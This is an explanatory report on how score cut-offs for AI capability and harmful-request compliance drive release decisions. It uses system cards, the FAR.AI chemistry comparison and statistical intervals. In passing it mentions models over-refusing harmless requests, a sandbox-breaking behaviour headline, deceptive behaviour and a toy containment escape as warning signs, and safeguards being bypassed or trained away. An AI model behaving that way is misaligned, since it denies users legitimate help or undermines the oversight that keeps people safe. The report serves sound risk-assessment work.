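# Setting and justifying cut-offs for AI capability and compliance in deployment decisions

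## What a cut-off is and where it enters a deployment decision

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Most of these tests measure whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons or with attacks on computer systems. They produce scores, such as the share of hard virology questions that a model answers correctly. To turn a score into advice on release, analysts compare it with a cut-off, a value that changes the verdict on the model when the score crosses it. For example, a model may count as dangerous if it scores above 80% on a test of hazardous knowledge, or as adequately safeguarded if it answers fewer than 5% of harmful requests.

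The verdict depends on the cut-off as much as on the score, yet analysts often give no reason for the value they use. Some say openly that they chose a cut-off to illustrate a method and do not claim it is right. Even an illustrative cut-off can affect the advice. In a comparison of four models on hazardous chemistry, for example, a different cut-off gives a different verdict. People who consider this a problem disagree about the remedy. Some would keep provisional cut-offs and revise them with experience, while others would derive them from a stated level of tolerable risk, or drop fixed cut-offs and argue from all the evidence.

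### One model from test to release

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the main figures from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests.

OpenAI first measured capability, which means what a model can do when it attempts a task. Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology is a common measure. The company asked GPT-Rosalind-6 a set of such questions, written with the firm Gryphon Scientific, 32 times and scored the most frequent answer. The model got 78.3% right and refused 9.4% of the questions. Because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 85.0%.

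OpenAI's indicative cut-off on this test is 80%. A higher score points to "High" capability, the second-highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores above the cut-off if refusals are counted as correct, and below it otherwise. Counting them as correct is the more cautious method, because it credits the model with answers it might have got wrong. By that method, the model exceeded the indicative cut-offs on three of four biological tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification.

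The release condition comes next. It is the form of access a developer gives to a model. The usual options are internal use, access for vetted users, a public API (a service that lets other software call the model) and downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind-6 to organisations it approves, which must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and control who uses the model.

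GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, uses the same weights. It scored only 63.3% on the same test before any adjustment, and it refused 29.2% of the questions. OpenAI did no further training between the two versions, so the 15-point gap can hardly reflect a difference in knowledge and presumably comes mostly from refusals.

For this reason analysts measure willingness separately, as a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) calls this the "response rate". The figure depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, uses a refusal test called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the test as 542 prompts in three tiers. The top tier holds the few topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict,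 so an answer there counts as a failure. The middle tier holds topics suitable for verified researchers. The bottom tier holds ordinary biology, where a refusal counts as a failure.

It also matters when the testing takes place. Pre-mitigation tests examine a model before safeguards such as refusal training and filters are in place, and post-mitigation tests examine it with the safeguards on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how far the two can diverge. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, all with the same underlying weights, on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders:

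- A version with no biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%.
- A version with the external filters off, but the model's own safeguards in place, refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused all of them.
- The versions with full production safeguards refused every request from the start.

The first result is a pre-mitigation measure of capability, and the last is a post-mitigation compliance rate of zero. The middle result matters because a user may get past the filters, or a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

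OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, four days after SecureBio's final report. ChatGPT subscribers and API customers got access at launch, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The model has the same High biological rating as GPT-Rosalind-6, which only approved organisations can use, so the capability rating alone did not determine who got access. Anthropic makes a similar split with a single underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it offers the model broadly as Fable 5.2, with strict safeguards, and to approved applicants as Mythos 5.2, with looser ones.

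A cut-off can also enter well before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

### Three things called thresholds

People in this field use the word "threshold" to mean a test score, a level of ability or a limit on harm, which causes much confusion.

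The 80% line on OpenAI's biology questions is a cut-off on a score. A capability threshold instead describes a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers the example of a system that can give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also notes that developers use this type of threshold more than any other.

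A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) sketch one for cybercrime, under which the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They take the idea from older industries such as US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

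Developers have not always distinguished risk thresholds from capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the name "risk thresholds" for levels of capability. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum regard compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, not as a basis for a final decision.

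In practice, a cut-off on a score is a proxy for a capability threshold, which is itself a proxy for a risk threshold. The public cares about harm, but nobody can observe the harm from a model that is not yet in use. Developers therefore describe an ability that would, in their judgement, make serious harm too likely. They cannot observe that ability directly either, so they write tests and choose a cut-off for each. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biological tests for assessing High capability and another for Critical.

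Each step in this chain needs an assumption. To infer capability from a score, the analyst assumes that the test resembles the real task and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, warn that attackers may build better tools around a model than the testers did, which would make the score too low.

An analyst cannot infer harm from a model's capability alone, but must also make assumptions about how many people would try to cause harm, how skilled they are, and how well others can defend themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after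 ChatGPT appeared. A likely reason is that writing the email was never the hard part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, and the figures are now old, so the example does not show that current models are harmless.

A simple formula shows what information is missing. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm of a success. In an invented example, criminals make 100 attempts a year at a certain attack, 1% succeed, and each success costs $10 million, so the expected harm is 100 × 0.01 × $10 million = $10 million a year. If a new model raises the chance of success to 2%, expected harm doubles to $20 million a year. The increase of one percentage point is the model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the same person without it.

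Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. The new model adds $10 million a year compared with a world with no AI help, but only $2 million if criminals can already reach 1.8% with an older model on the market. Both figures are correct, so neither is complete unless the analyst names the baseline. A test score may help estimate the chance of success, but it doesn't measure the number of attempts or the cost of each success.

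### What a formal risk assessment contains

In industries with a long safety record, a risk assessment has four parts: a scenario that traces how harm would come about, an estimate of its likelihood, an estimate of its severity, and a risk acceptance criterion, which is the rule an organisation uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Severity is measured in units such as deaths or money, and some recent laws define catastrophe in these units.

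*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a cyber scenario that illustrates the first part of an assessment. A moderately resourced criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, using AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. A full assessment would go on to estimate how many such attacks succeed in a year and what they cost, and then compare the result with the acceptance criterion. Standards call the estimating "risk analysis" and the comparison "risk evaluation". If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and repeats both steps.

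The acceptance criterion can be a pair of limits instead of a single number. Koessler and colleagues describe the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For risks between two such limits, many industries apply a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would grossly outweigh the benefit.

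For AI models, developers usually have scenarios and at least a rough idea of severity. They most often lack estimates of likelihood, along with an acceptance criterion that refers to harm. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but mostly not how probable that was. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found that companies usually used capability thresholds in place of the acceptance criterion. The Frontier Model Forum attributes the gap to the lack of historical data and the possibility of failures that nobody has seen before. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can draw on accident records and on failures that engineers understand well.

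Safety margins and safety cases are meant to help with this uncertainty. A safety margin is a deliberate gap between a cut-off and the level thought to be dangerous. If analysts think danger begins at 80% on some test, they might set the cut-off at 70%. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It can draw on test scores without making any single score decisive, although methods for writing safety cases about AI are still at an early stage.

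### Why analysts draw a line at all

A model's score can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, but a company must either release the model to the public or not. If higher scores make the company less willing to release, its decision must change from yes to no at some score, even if nobody has written that score down. Releasing in stages makes the choice less abrupt, but each step from internal use to vetted users to the public still needs its own decision.

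A cut-off is hard for outsiders to check if it isn't stated as a number. Anthropic describes its biology threshold in words. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the company that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but complained that nobody could tell what higher number would have counted as crossing it.

Companies also have reasons to set cut-offs early. Once a finished model is waiting for release, they have strong incentives to find its risks acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes this kind of reasoning harder. Safeguards against severe biological or cyber misuse can also take a long time to build, and an early cut-off lets companies start sooner.

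A sharp cut-off makes small measurement errors important. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the cut-off is 80%, and a model answers 78 correctly. Another 100 questions of the same difficulty would probably have produced a slightly different score. A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies compatible with the measured score, given the number of questions. At the usual 95% level, it extends about 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or 8 percentage points, on either side of the score. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 86%, so the testers cannot tell which side of the cut-off it is on. At the same score, they would need more than 1,600 questions before the whole interval fell below 80%.

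Even that calculation covers only the chance error from the selection of questions. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and adding more questions does not remove this source of error.

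## How the choice of cut-off changes the verdict on a model

In March 2025, Dillon Bowen and three colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, compared four models on hazardous chemistry. Their paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, sorts the models using two scores and two cut-offs. The results are simple enough for readers to recalculate each verdict with different cut-offs.

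The authors used the comparison to illustrate their argument that companies should publish tests of their models from both before and after mitigation. Most companies published only one kind. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later blog post about the paper, credits OpenAI with reporting both for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude but published no results for the safeguarded ones. Google had reported only on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests of its R1 model.

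### The two tests and their results

To measure capability, the researchers used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of a public test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Ideally they would have tested the models before mitigation, but outsiders had no access to those versions. They tested the released models instead, assuming that the questions are too mild to trigger a refusal. Later evidence supports this assumption. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model and three comparable ones, one model refused 1.7% of the WMDP-Chem questions and the others refused none.

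To measure compliance, the researchers rewrote WMDP-Chem questions as 39 open-ended requests that a person trying to build a chemical weapon might send. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 70–75%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the harmful requests, and the other three models with 10–15%.

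The paper's methods text describes the accuracy figures as coming from multiple-choice questions, but the caption of the results figure refers to open-ended ones. The methods text is probably right, because the blog post also describes accuracy as a score on the original questions, before the rewriting. The format affects what a cut-off means. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses every answer will get about 25% right. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. An accuracy of 60% then corresponds to being able to answer about 47% of the questions without guessing, and 80% to about 73%. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, a 60% cut-off would be much harder to reach.

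### Four verdicts from two cut-offs

A cut-off on accuracy divides the models into high and low capability, and a cut-off on compliance divides them into high and low compliance. Together they give four quadrants, each with its own advice on release:

- High capability and high compliance: the developer needs stronger safeguards before any deployment ("fix first").
- High capability and low compliance: the developer can offer the model through a controlled API, but must keep the weights secure, because someone who obtained them could train the refusals away ("API only").
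- Low capability and low compliance: the model may be safe even with broader access ("broad access").
- Low capability and high compliance: the model may be deployable because it knows too little to help much, but its safeguards would not be good enough for a more capable successor ("usable for now").

The blog post applies cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. These put GPT-4o under "fix first", o1 under "API only", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro under "broad access". If the accuracy cut-off is 80% instead, GPT-4o counts as a low-capability model and becomes "usable for now". The advice for the same model then changes from no deployment to possible deployment.

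The researchers do not defend either number. In the main text of the paper, they describe compliance only as "low" or "high", without giving a figure. The 20% figure appears four months later in the post, where Bowen and colleagues call both values "arbitrary benchmarks" and describe the exercise as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation. In an appendix to the paper, they also raise doubts about the open-ended accuracy scores and the automated grader.

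These warnings are clear, but they do not accompany every statement of the results. The summary at the top of the post reports that GPT-4o has "high dangerous capabilities" without mentioning a cut-off. GPT-4o's capability is "high" only because the researchers set the cut-off at 60%. That cut-off was illustrative, but a reader who stops at the summary would take the label for a measured fact about the model.

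### What happens when both cut-offs move

The table below gives the verdicts for four accuracy cut-offs and three compliance cut-offs. The 5% column matches the criterion of fewer than 1 in 20 that xAI has used for its own models. The 20% column uses the cut-off from the blog post, and the 60% column is deliberately lax.

| Accuracy cut-off | Compliance cut-off 5% | Compliance cut-off 20% | Compliance cut-off 60% |
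|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fix first: all four | Fix first: GPT-4o<br>API only: o1, Claude, Gemini | API only: all four |
| 50% | Fix first: o1, GPT-4o, Claude<br>Usable for now: Gemini | Fix first: GPT-4o<br>API only: o1, Claude<br>Broad access: Gemini | API only: o1, GPT-4o, Claude<br>Broad access: Gemini |
| 60% | Fix first: o1, GPT-4o<br>Usable for now: Claude, Gemini | Fix first: GPT-4o<br>API only: o1<br>Broad access: Claude, Gemini | API only: o1, GPT-4o<br>Broad access: Claude, Gemini |
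| 80% | Usable for now: all four | Usable for now: GPT-4o<br>Broad access: o1, Claude, Gemini | Broad access: all four |

Every model receives each of the four verdicts somewhere in the table. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini get the same verdict as in the blog post in six of the twelve cells, and Claude does in four. These counts are not probabilities, since some cells are much easier to defend than others. For example, few people would call a model adequately safeguarded if it answered more than half of all requests for help with chemical weapons.

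Some verdicts change when a cut-off moves only slightly. If the accuracy cut-off drops from 60% to 50%, Claude moves from "broad access" to "API only". This matters a great deal if broad access includes downloadable weights, because a developer can withdraw an API but not weights that people have already copied. If the compliance cut-off drops from 20% to 5%, o1 joins GPT-4o under "fix first", even though it refuses 85–90% of the requests.

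Comparisons between models depend less on the cut-offs than the verdicts do. GPT-4o scored higher than Claude and Gemini on both capability and compliance, so no pair of cut-offs can give it more lenient advice than either of them. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on the cut-offs either. GPT-4o and o1 have similar accuracy but very different compliance, while o1 and Gemini have similar compliance but very different accuracy, so anyone who saw only one of the two scores would miss a large difference between models.

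### How much of the result could be chance

The 39 requests are a small sample of the harmful requests someone could make. Each one is worth 2.6 percentage points. No model can comply with exactly half of 39 requests, so GPT-4o's 50% must mean 19 or 20. The other three models, at 10–15%, complied with about four to six.

For counts this small, the simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable. Statisticians use an exact method instead, which keeps every true rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or surprisingly low. It gives these 95% intervals:

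| Requests answered | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 39 | 10% | 3–24% |
| 6 of 39 | 15% | 6–31% |
| 20 of 39 | 51% | 35–68% |

The method used to calculate the interval can change the verdict. For 4 of 39, the simple formula gives an interval from about 1% to just under 20%, so an analyst using it would conclude that the model is below the 20% cut-off. The exact interval reaches 24%, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

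GPT-4o's higher compliance is unlikely to be chance. Its interval does not overlap with those of the other models, even if it complied with 19 requests and one of the others with six. Its rate is also clearly above 20%, but its interval contains 60%, the laxest cut-off, so we cannot tell from the data whether its rate is above or below that cut-off. The differences among the other three models are far too small to be meaningful, and none of the three is reliably below 20%. For its interval to stay below 20% on this test, a model could comply with at most two requests.

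A test of 39 requests is too small to show that a model meets the 5% cut-off. Even if the model refused all 39, its true compliance rate could be as high as 9%. Testers would need at least 72 requests, all refused, to bring the top of the interval below 5%.

The accuracy figures are more precise because they come from about ten times as many questions. For a score of 55% on 400 questions, the interval extends about 5 points either way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives similar margins, 4.2 to 4.6 points, for its own WMDP-Chem scores. The intervals for o1 and GPT-4o lie between 65% and 79%, above the 60% cut-off and below the 80% one. GPT-4o's verdict is therefore reversed by the change in cut-off, not by chance.

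Claude's interval runs from 50% to 60%, almost exactly matching the cut-offs in two rows of the table, and Gemini's runs from 40% to 50%. If Claude's true accuracy is near one end of its interval, it has close to an even chance of passing the cut-off at that end. The 10-point difference between Claude and Gemini is still too large to attribute to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points.

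None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the grader. If it wrongly recorded four of o1's compliant responses as refusals, correcting them would raise the compliance rate from about 10% to 21%, above the cut-off. Such problems are common in the safety testing of language models. The paper *Position* (2025) lists small datasets, inconsistent selection of test items, varied automated judges and a lack of manual checks. It also criticises testers for directly comparing attacks that get one attempt with attacks that get many. A compliance rate based on one attempt per request may be too low for a user who repeats a request.

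### A verdict that survives a change of cut-off

Some verdicts barely depend on where the cut-off is set. A medical example shows this more clearly than most AI safety tests, because its results are so far from its cut-offs. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five statistical models to predict chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in India, and then tested them on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

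Before the analysis, Eniolade set eight criteria for deployment, seven of them with a numerical cut-off. A model earns two points for each criterion it meets and one point if it misses by no more than 20% of the cut-off, for a maximum of 16. No model scored more than 4. His description of the checklist includes no pass mark for the total, but every model would fail under any sensible one.

Three of the criteria concern calibration, which is how well predicted risks match reality. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them should have the disease. The calibration error is the average difference between the predicted and actual shares. Eniolade required the error on the Boston patients to be no more than 0.10 and to differ by at most 0.05 from the error on the Indian test patients. He also required the error to differ by less than 0.05 between groups of patients, so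 that a model would not be much less reliable for one group than for another.

Every model failed all three. The differences between age groups ranged from 0.148 to 0.209, so the limit would have to almost triple for one model to pass. The overall errors on the Boston patients ranged from 0.68 to 0.76, in each case at least 0.67 higher than on the Indian patients. Since 23.7% of the Boston patients had the disease, the highest error is about what a model would get by assigning every patient a 100% probability of having it.

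Sampling error matters more for the age-group failures than for the failures on overall calibration. For overall calibration, the lowest confidence bound for any model is 0.594, about six times the limit, so neither the choice of cut-off nor chance accounts for the failures. The age-group result compares 55 younger patients with 42 older ones, and Eniolade calls it exploratory. He gives no interval for the difference, but the intervals for the whole sample suggest that it would be roughly 0.17 either way, so the true difference could be below 0.05. He also tested all five models on the same patients, so the five failures are not independent evidence. The verdict on age groups does not change when the cut-off moves, but it could change with a larger sample.

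One criterion on the same checklist is more sensitive to its cut-off. It requires a model to give a single clear answer, rather than an ambiguous or empty one, for at least 70% of patients. One model did so for 80.4%, so it passes but would narrowly miss a cut-off of 85%. A near miss still earns one point, so the model would lose only one point and the overall verdict would not change.

The reliability of a stable verdict also depends on the quality of the test. The Boston data come from a small public sample meant for software development and lack seven of the 24 measurements that the models rely on. Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test, not as an estimate of performance in a real clinic.

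Tests of AI models can produce stable verdicts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models with downloadable weights on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The scores ranged from 48.3% to 61%. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% is better than the median expert biologist achieved on questions from their own field. All 13 models would exceed a cut-off of 31%, and they would still do so if it rose to 48%. The order of the models is much less certain, because the top five are within one percentage point of each other. In the FAR.AI comparison, the order between some of the models was fairly reliable but the verdicts were not.

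### Testing a verdict by varying the cut-off

Analysts in many fields use sensitivity analysis, changing an uncertain assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. This is easy to do for a cut-off on a single score, because the verdict changes only when the cut-off passes that score. A model with 72% accuracy is rated as having high capability at any cut-off below 72% and low capability at any cut-off above it.

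The analyst therefore needs the confidence interval for the score and a range of cut-offs that a reasonable person could defend. If the whole interval lies above that range, the score is high at every defensible cut-off, and if the whole interval lies below it, the score is low at every one. If the two overlap, the result depends on the choice of cut-off or on which questions happened to be on the test, and the analyst should report that instead of a firm verdict.

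Suppose that the defensible range is 60–80% for accuracy and 5–20% for compliance. These ranges are themselves only examples, but they show what the method adds in the FAR.AI case:

- GPT-4o has high compliance at every cut-off in the range, while its capability could count as high or low. Its verdict is either "fix first" or "usable for now", depending on how much chemical knowledge is dangerous.
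- The intervals for o1 overlap with the range on both scores, so any of the four verdicts is possible.
- Gemini has low capability throughout, and so does Claude, though only just. Their compliance could count as high or low. Both models may be deployable in either case, and the open question is how broadly.

This is more useful to a decision-maker than a single chart with lines at 60% and 20%. For GPT-4o, it shows that more compliance testing would help little and that people who disagree about the model should discuss the accuracy cut-off.

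The method needs a reason for each end of the range. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the score from guessing gives a floor, because a cut-off at 25% would classify a model that answers at random as dangerous. Expert scores, where they exist, may be another reference point. The limit on compliance with harmful requests cannot simply be as low as possible, because models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones. Reflection AI saw this during one stage of Beam's safety training, when refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later stage partly reversed both changes, but the finished model still fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless requests.

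The choice of range can also be arbitrary, since an analyst can pick a narrow range to get a firm verdict or a wide one to avoid a verdict. But a range is easier to agree on than a single value. People who would never settle on 65% or 75% may still accept that the cut-off belongs between 60% and 80%. If the analyst also publishes the score at which the verdict changes, readers can apply their own cut-off without repeating the analysis.

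A scale with more steps still has abrupt cut-offs. Eniolade's one-point band for near misses makes each failure less abrupt, but a tiny change in the result can still take a model from one point to none. For future versions of the checklist, he suggests calculating how likely it is, given the sample, that the model truly exceeds the cut-off for each criterion.

### The same cut-offs on current models

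The four models in the FAR.AI comparison date from 2024, and newer models score much higher on WMDP-Chem. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives accuracies of 87.3% for Grok 4.5 and 85.3% for Grok 4.6. Reflection AI found scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for models with downloadable weights. The intervals in this table assume that each developer used all 408 questions in the set.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | At a 60% cut-off | At an 80% cut-off |
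|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 87.3% | 84–91% | High | High |
| Grok 4.6 | 85.3% | 82–89% | High | High |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | 74–82% | High | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 73–81% | High | Unclear |
| Beam | 62.4% | 58–67% | Unclear | Low |

In 2025, a 60% cut-off separated the OpenAI models from Claude and Gemini. Most of these models now score above it, and their accuracy scores no longer distinguish them well. Only the Grok models are clearly above an 80% cut-off. The developers ran the test under different conditions, so small differences between the Grok models and the others mean little.

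xAI says that Grok 4.6 is below the thresholds for dangerous knowledge in its own safety framework. But the model's accuracy exceeds even the 80% cut-off, and it would count as a high-capability model in the FAR.AI scheme. xAI also reports that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous requests in an internal chemistry test. That would place it under "API only", and xAI does offer it through an API, as well as in other firms' software. The model card does not give the number of chemistry requests, so readers cannot calculate how high the true compliance rate might be.

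A difference of a few points can change the advice on a real release, as it does for Reflection AI's model Beam. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many types of harm, which suggests a compliance rate of about 11%. With cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, Beam has high capability and low compliance, and the advice would be to offer it only through an API and keep the weights secure. With an accuracy cut-off of 65%, the advice changes to "broad access", which fits Reflection AI's decision to make the weights public. Beam's accuracy is only 2.4 points above 60%, well within the margin of error.

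Reflection AI based its decision on a wider set of tests rather than on either cut-off, and concluded that Beam has a "Limited" effect on the risk from chemical weapons. It also says that higher accuracy on WMDP-Chem does not by itself show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

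## The case for provisional cut-offs

A provisional cut-off is a value that a developer adopts now and expects to revise. Its defenders argue that companies must decide about new models long before anyone can estimate the harm with confidence. In their view, a rough cut-off leads to better decisions than none, provided that the developer sets it early and low and lets others criticise it.

The pace of releases is a large part of the case for provisional cut-offs. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), SpaceXAI (called xAI until July 2026) released Grok 4.6 only a month after its previous flagship model. A careful study of the earlier model's risks could hardly have been finished in that time.

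### Deciding before anyone can measure the risk

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a limit on harm would be the most direct basis for a decision, but such a limit would need reliable estimates of risk, and many parties would have to discuss which trade-offs are acceptable. In the meantime, the Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, because a developer can test for an ability while estimates of harm are still uncertain. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in a method that its members can already apply, but harm is indeed difficult to estimate.

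In 2024, Holden Karnofsky set out a fuller version of the argument in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped to develop the idea of "if-then commitments" the year before. Under such a commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X (the "tripwire"), safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or further development until they are.

His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

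People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still make the same commitment. Someone who expects no model to reach the tripwire for 20 years gives up little by promising safeguards at that point, and someone who expects it next year gets the safeguards in time. The commitment was easier to accept in 2024, when Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably lacked the relevant ability. OpenAI now gives its leading models a High rating for biology, so a similar promise brings immediate burdens.

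Karnofsky's tripwire is a capability threshold described in words. A developer still has to choose a test and a score to represent "a substantial chance", and Karnofsky says that whether any commitment is wise depends on such specifics.

Setting the cut-off in advance also guards against the launch-time pressure that Koessler and colleagues describe. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. The online post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the warning signs that people might have listed in 2020 as reasons to pause AI development. They include apparently deceptive behaviour, an escape from containment in a toy example, and "some degree of agentic capabilities" (an ability to act independently). The post argues that models have since shown such signs and that developers should behave as if they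 had promised to pause. Because nobody had made that promise, no company had to explain why it continued development.

The example also shows that a fixed cut-off set early can be in the wrong place and still be hard to argue away. Many useful products have some ability to act independently, so a strict reading of the 2020 list would have stopped harmless models too.

Defenders of provisional cut-offs want a procedure for revising them. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and studies company policies, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all of them provide for updates. Google DeepMind, for example, sets its thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities each would require. The thresholds can change as this analysis improves, and by December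 2025 the company had reached version 3.0 of its framework. Microsoft likewise expects its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to be "revised significantly over time" as the science of risk management develops.

Allowing revisions could let a company move a cut-off just before its model crosses it. A policy template by METR partly addresses this risk by requiring a named committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. The company must also publish the change and keep earlier versions available.

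### How a low cut-off can reassure

The same document, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. Under the framework, companies run cheap tests first and add expensive ones only if a model does well.

The reasoning depends on choosing tasks that any dangerous model could do. If a model cannot find a mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol, even after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, it probably cannot guide an amateur through making a weapon. A model that does find the mistake may still be harmless, so testers then give it harder tasks.

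An invented example shows how much a low score can tell us. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would score below the cut-off 5% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model does score below the cut-off, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.9%.

A low score is strong evidence that a model is safe. A score above the cut-off raises the chance that the model is dangerous to about 21%, so it is still more likely to be harmless. Halting every model above the cut-off would therefore be excessive, but testing them further makes sense.

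A low score is reassuring mainly because the test misses only 5% of dangerous models. If it missed half of them, a low score would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.5%. A test can miss dangerous models because its tasks are not necessary for causing harm, because the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or because the cut-off is too high. Lowering the cut-off helps only with the last two.

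### What makes a cut-off conservative

METR does not fill in the cut-offs in its template. Beside each blank it lists reference scores, and it tells developers to choose a value significantly below them. These are the reference scores for the two biological tests:

| Test | Human experts | OpenAI's o1 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols) | 79% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 57.4% |
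| BioLP-Bench (finding the mistake in a protocol) | 38.4% | 33% (o1) | 20% |

METR says developers should set cut-off scores "conservatively to err on the side of safety". But a cut-off is conservative only in relation to the score at which danger begins, which nobody knows. A developer might choose 25% on BioLP-Bench, about 13 points below the average expert. That cut-off is too high if a model that scores 20% can already help a novice past the hardest step, and much lower than necessary if only a model well above expert level is dangerous.

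Earlier models' scores are a firmer basis for a provisional cut-off than experts' scores. GPT-4o was already available to the public, so releasing a clearly weaker model would probably add little risk. A developer can make this argument about marginal risk without knowing what score would make a model dangerous, but it has to test its model under the same conditions as GPT-4o. METR's ProtocolQA figure for GPT-4o, for example, uses the most common of 32 answers, while its BioLP-Bench figure uses a single attempt. The argument also helps only developers that are behind the leaders, because the company with the most capable model has no stronger earlier model to compare it with.

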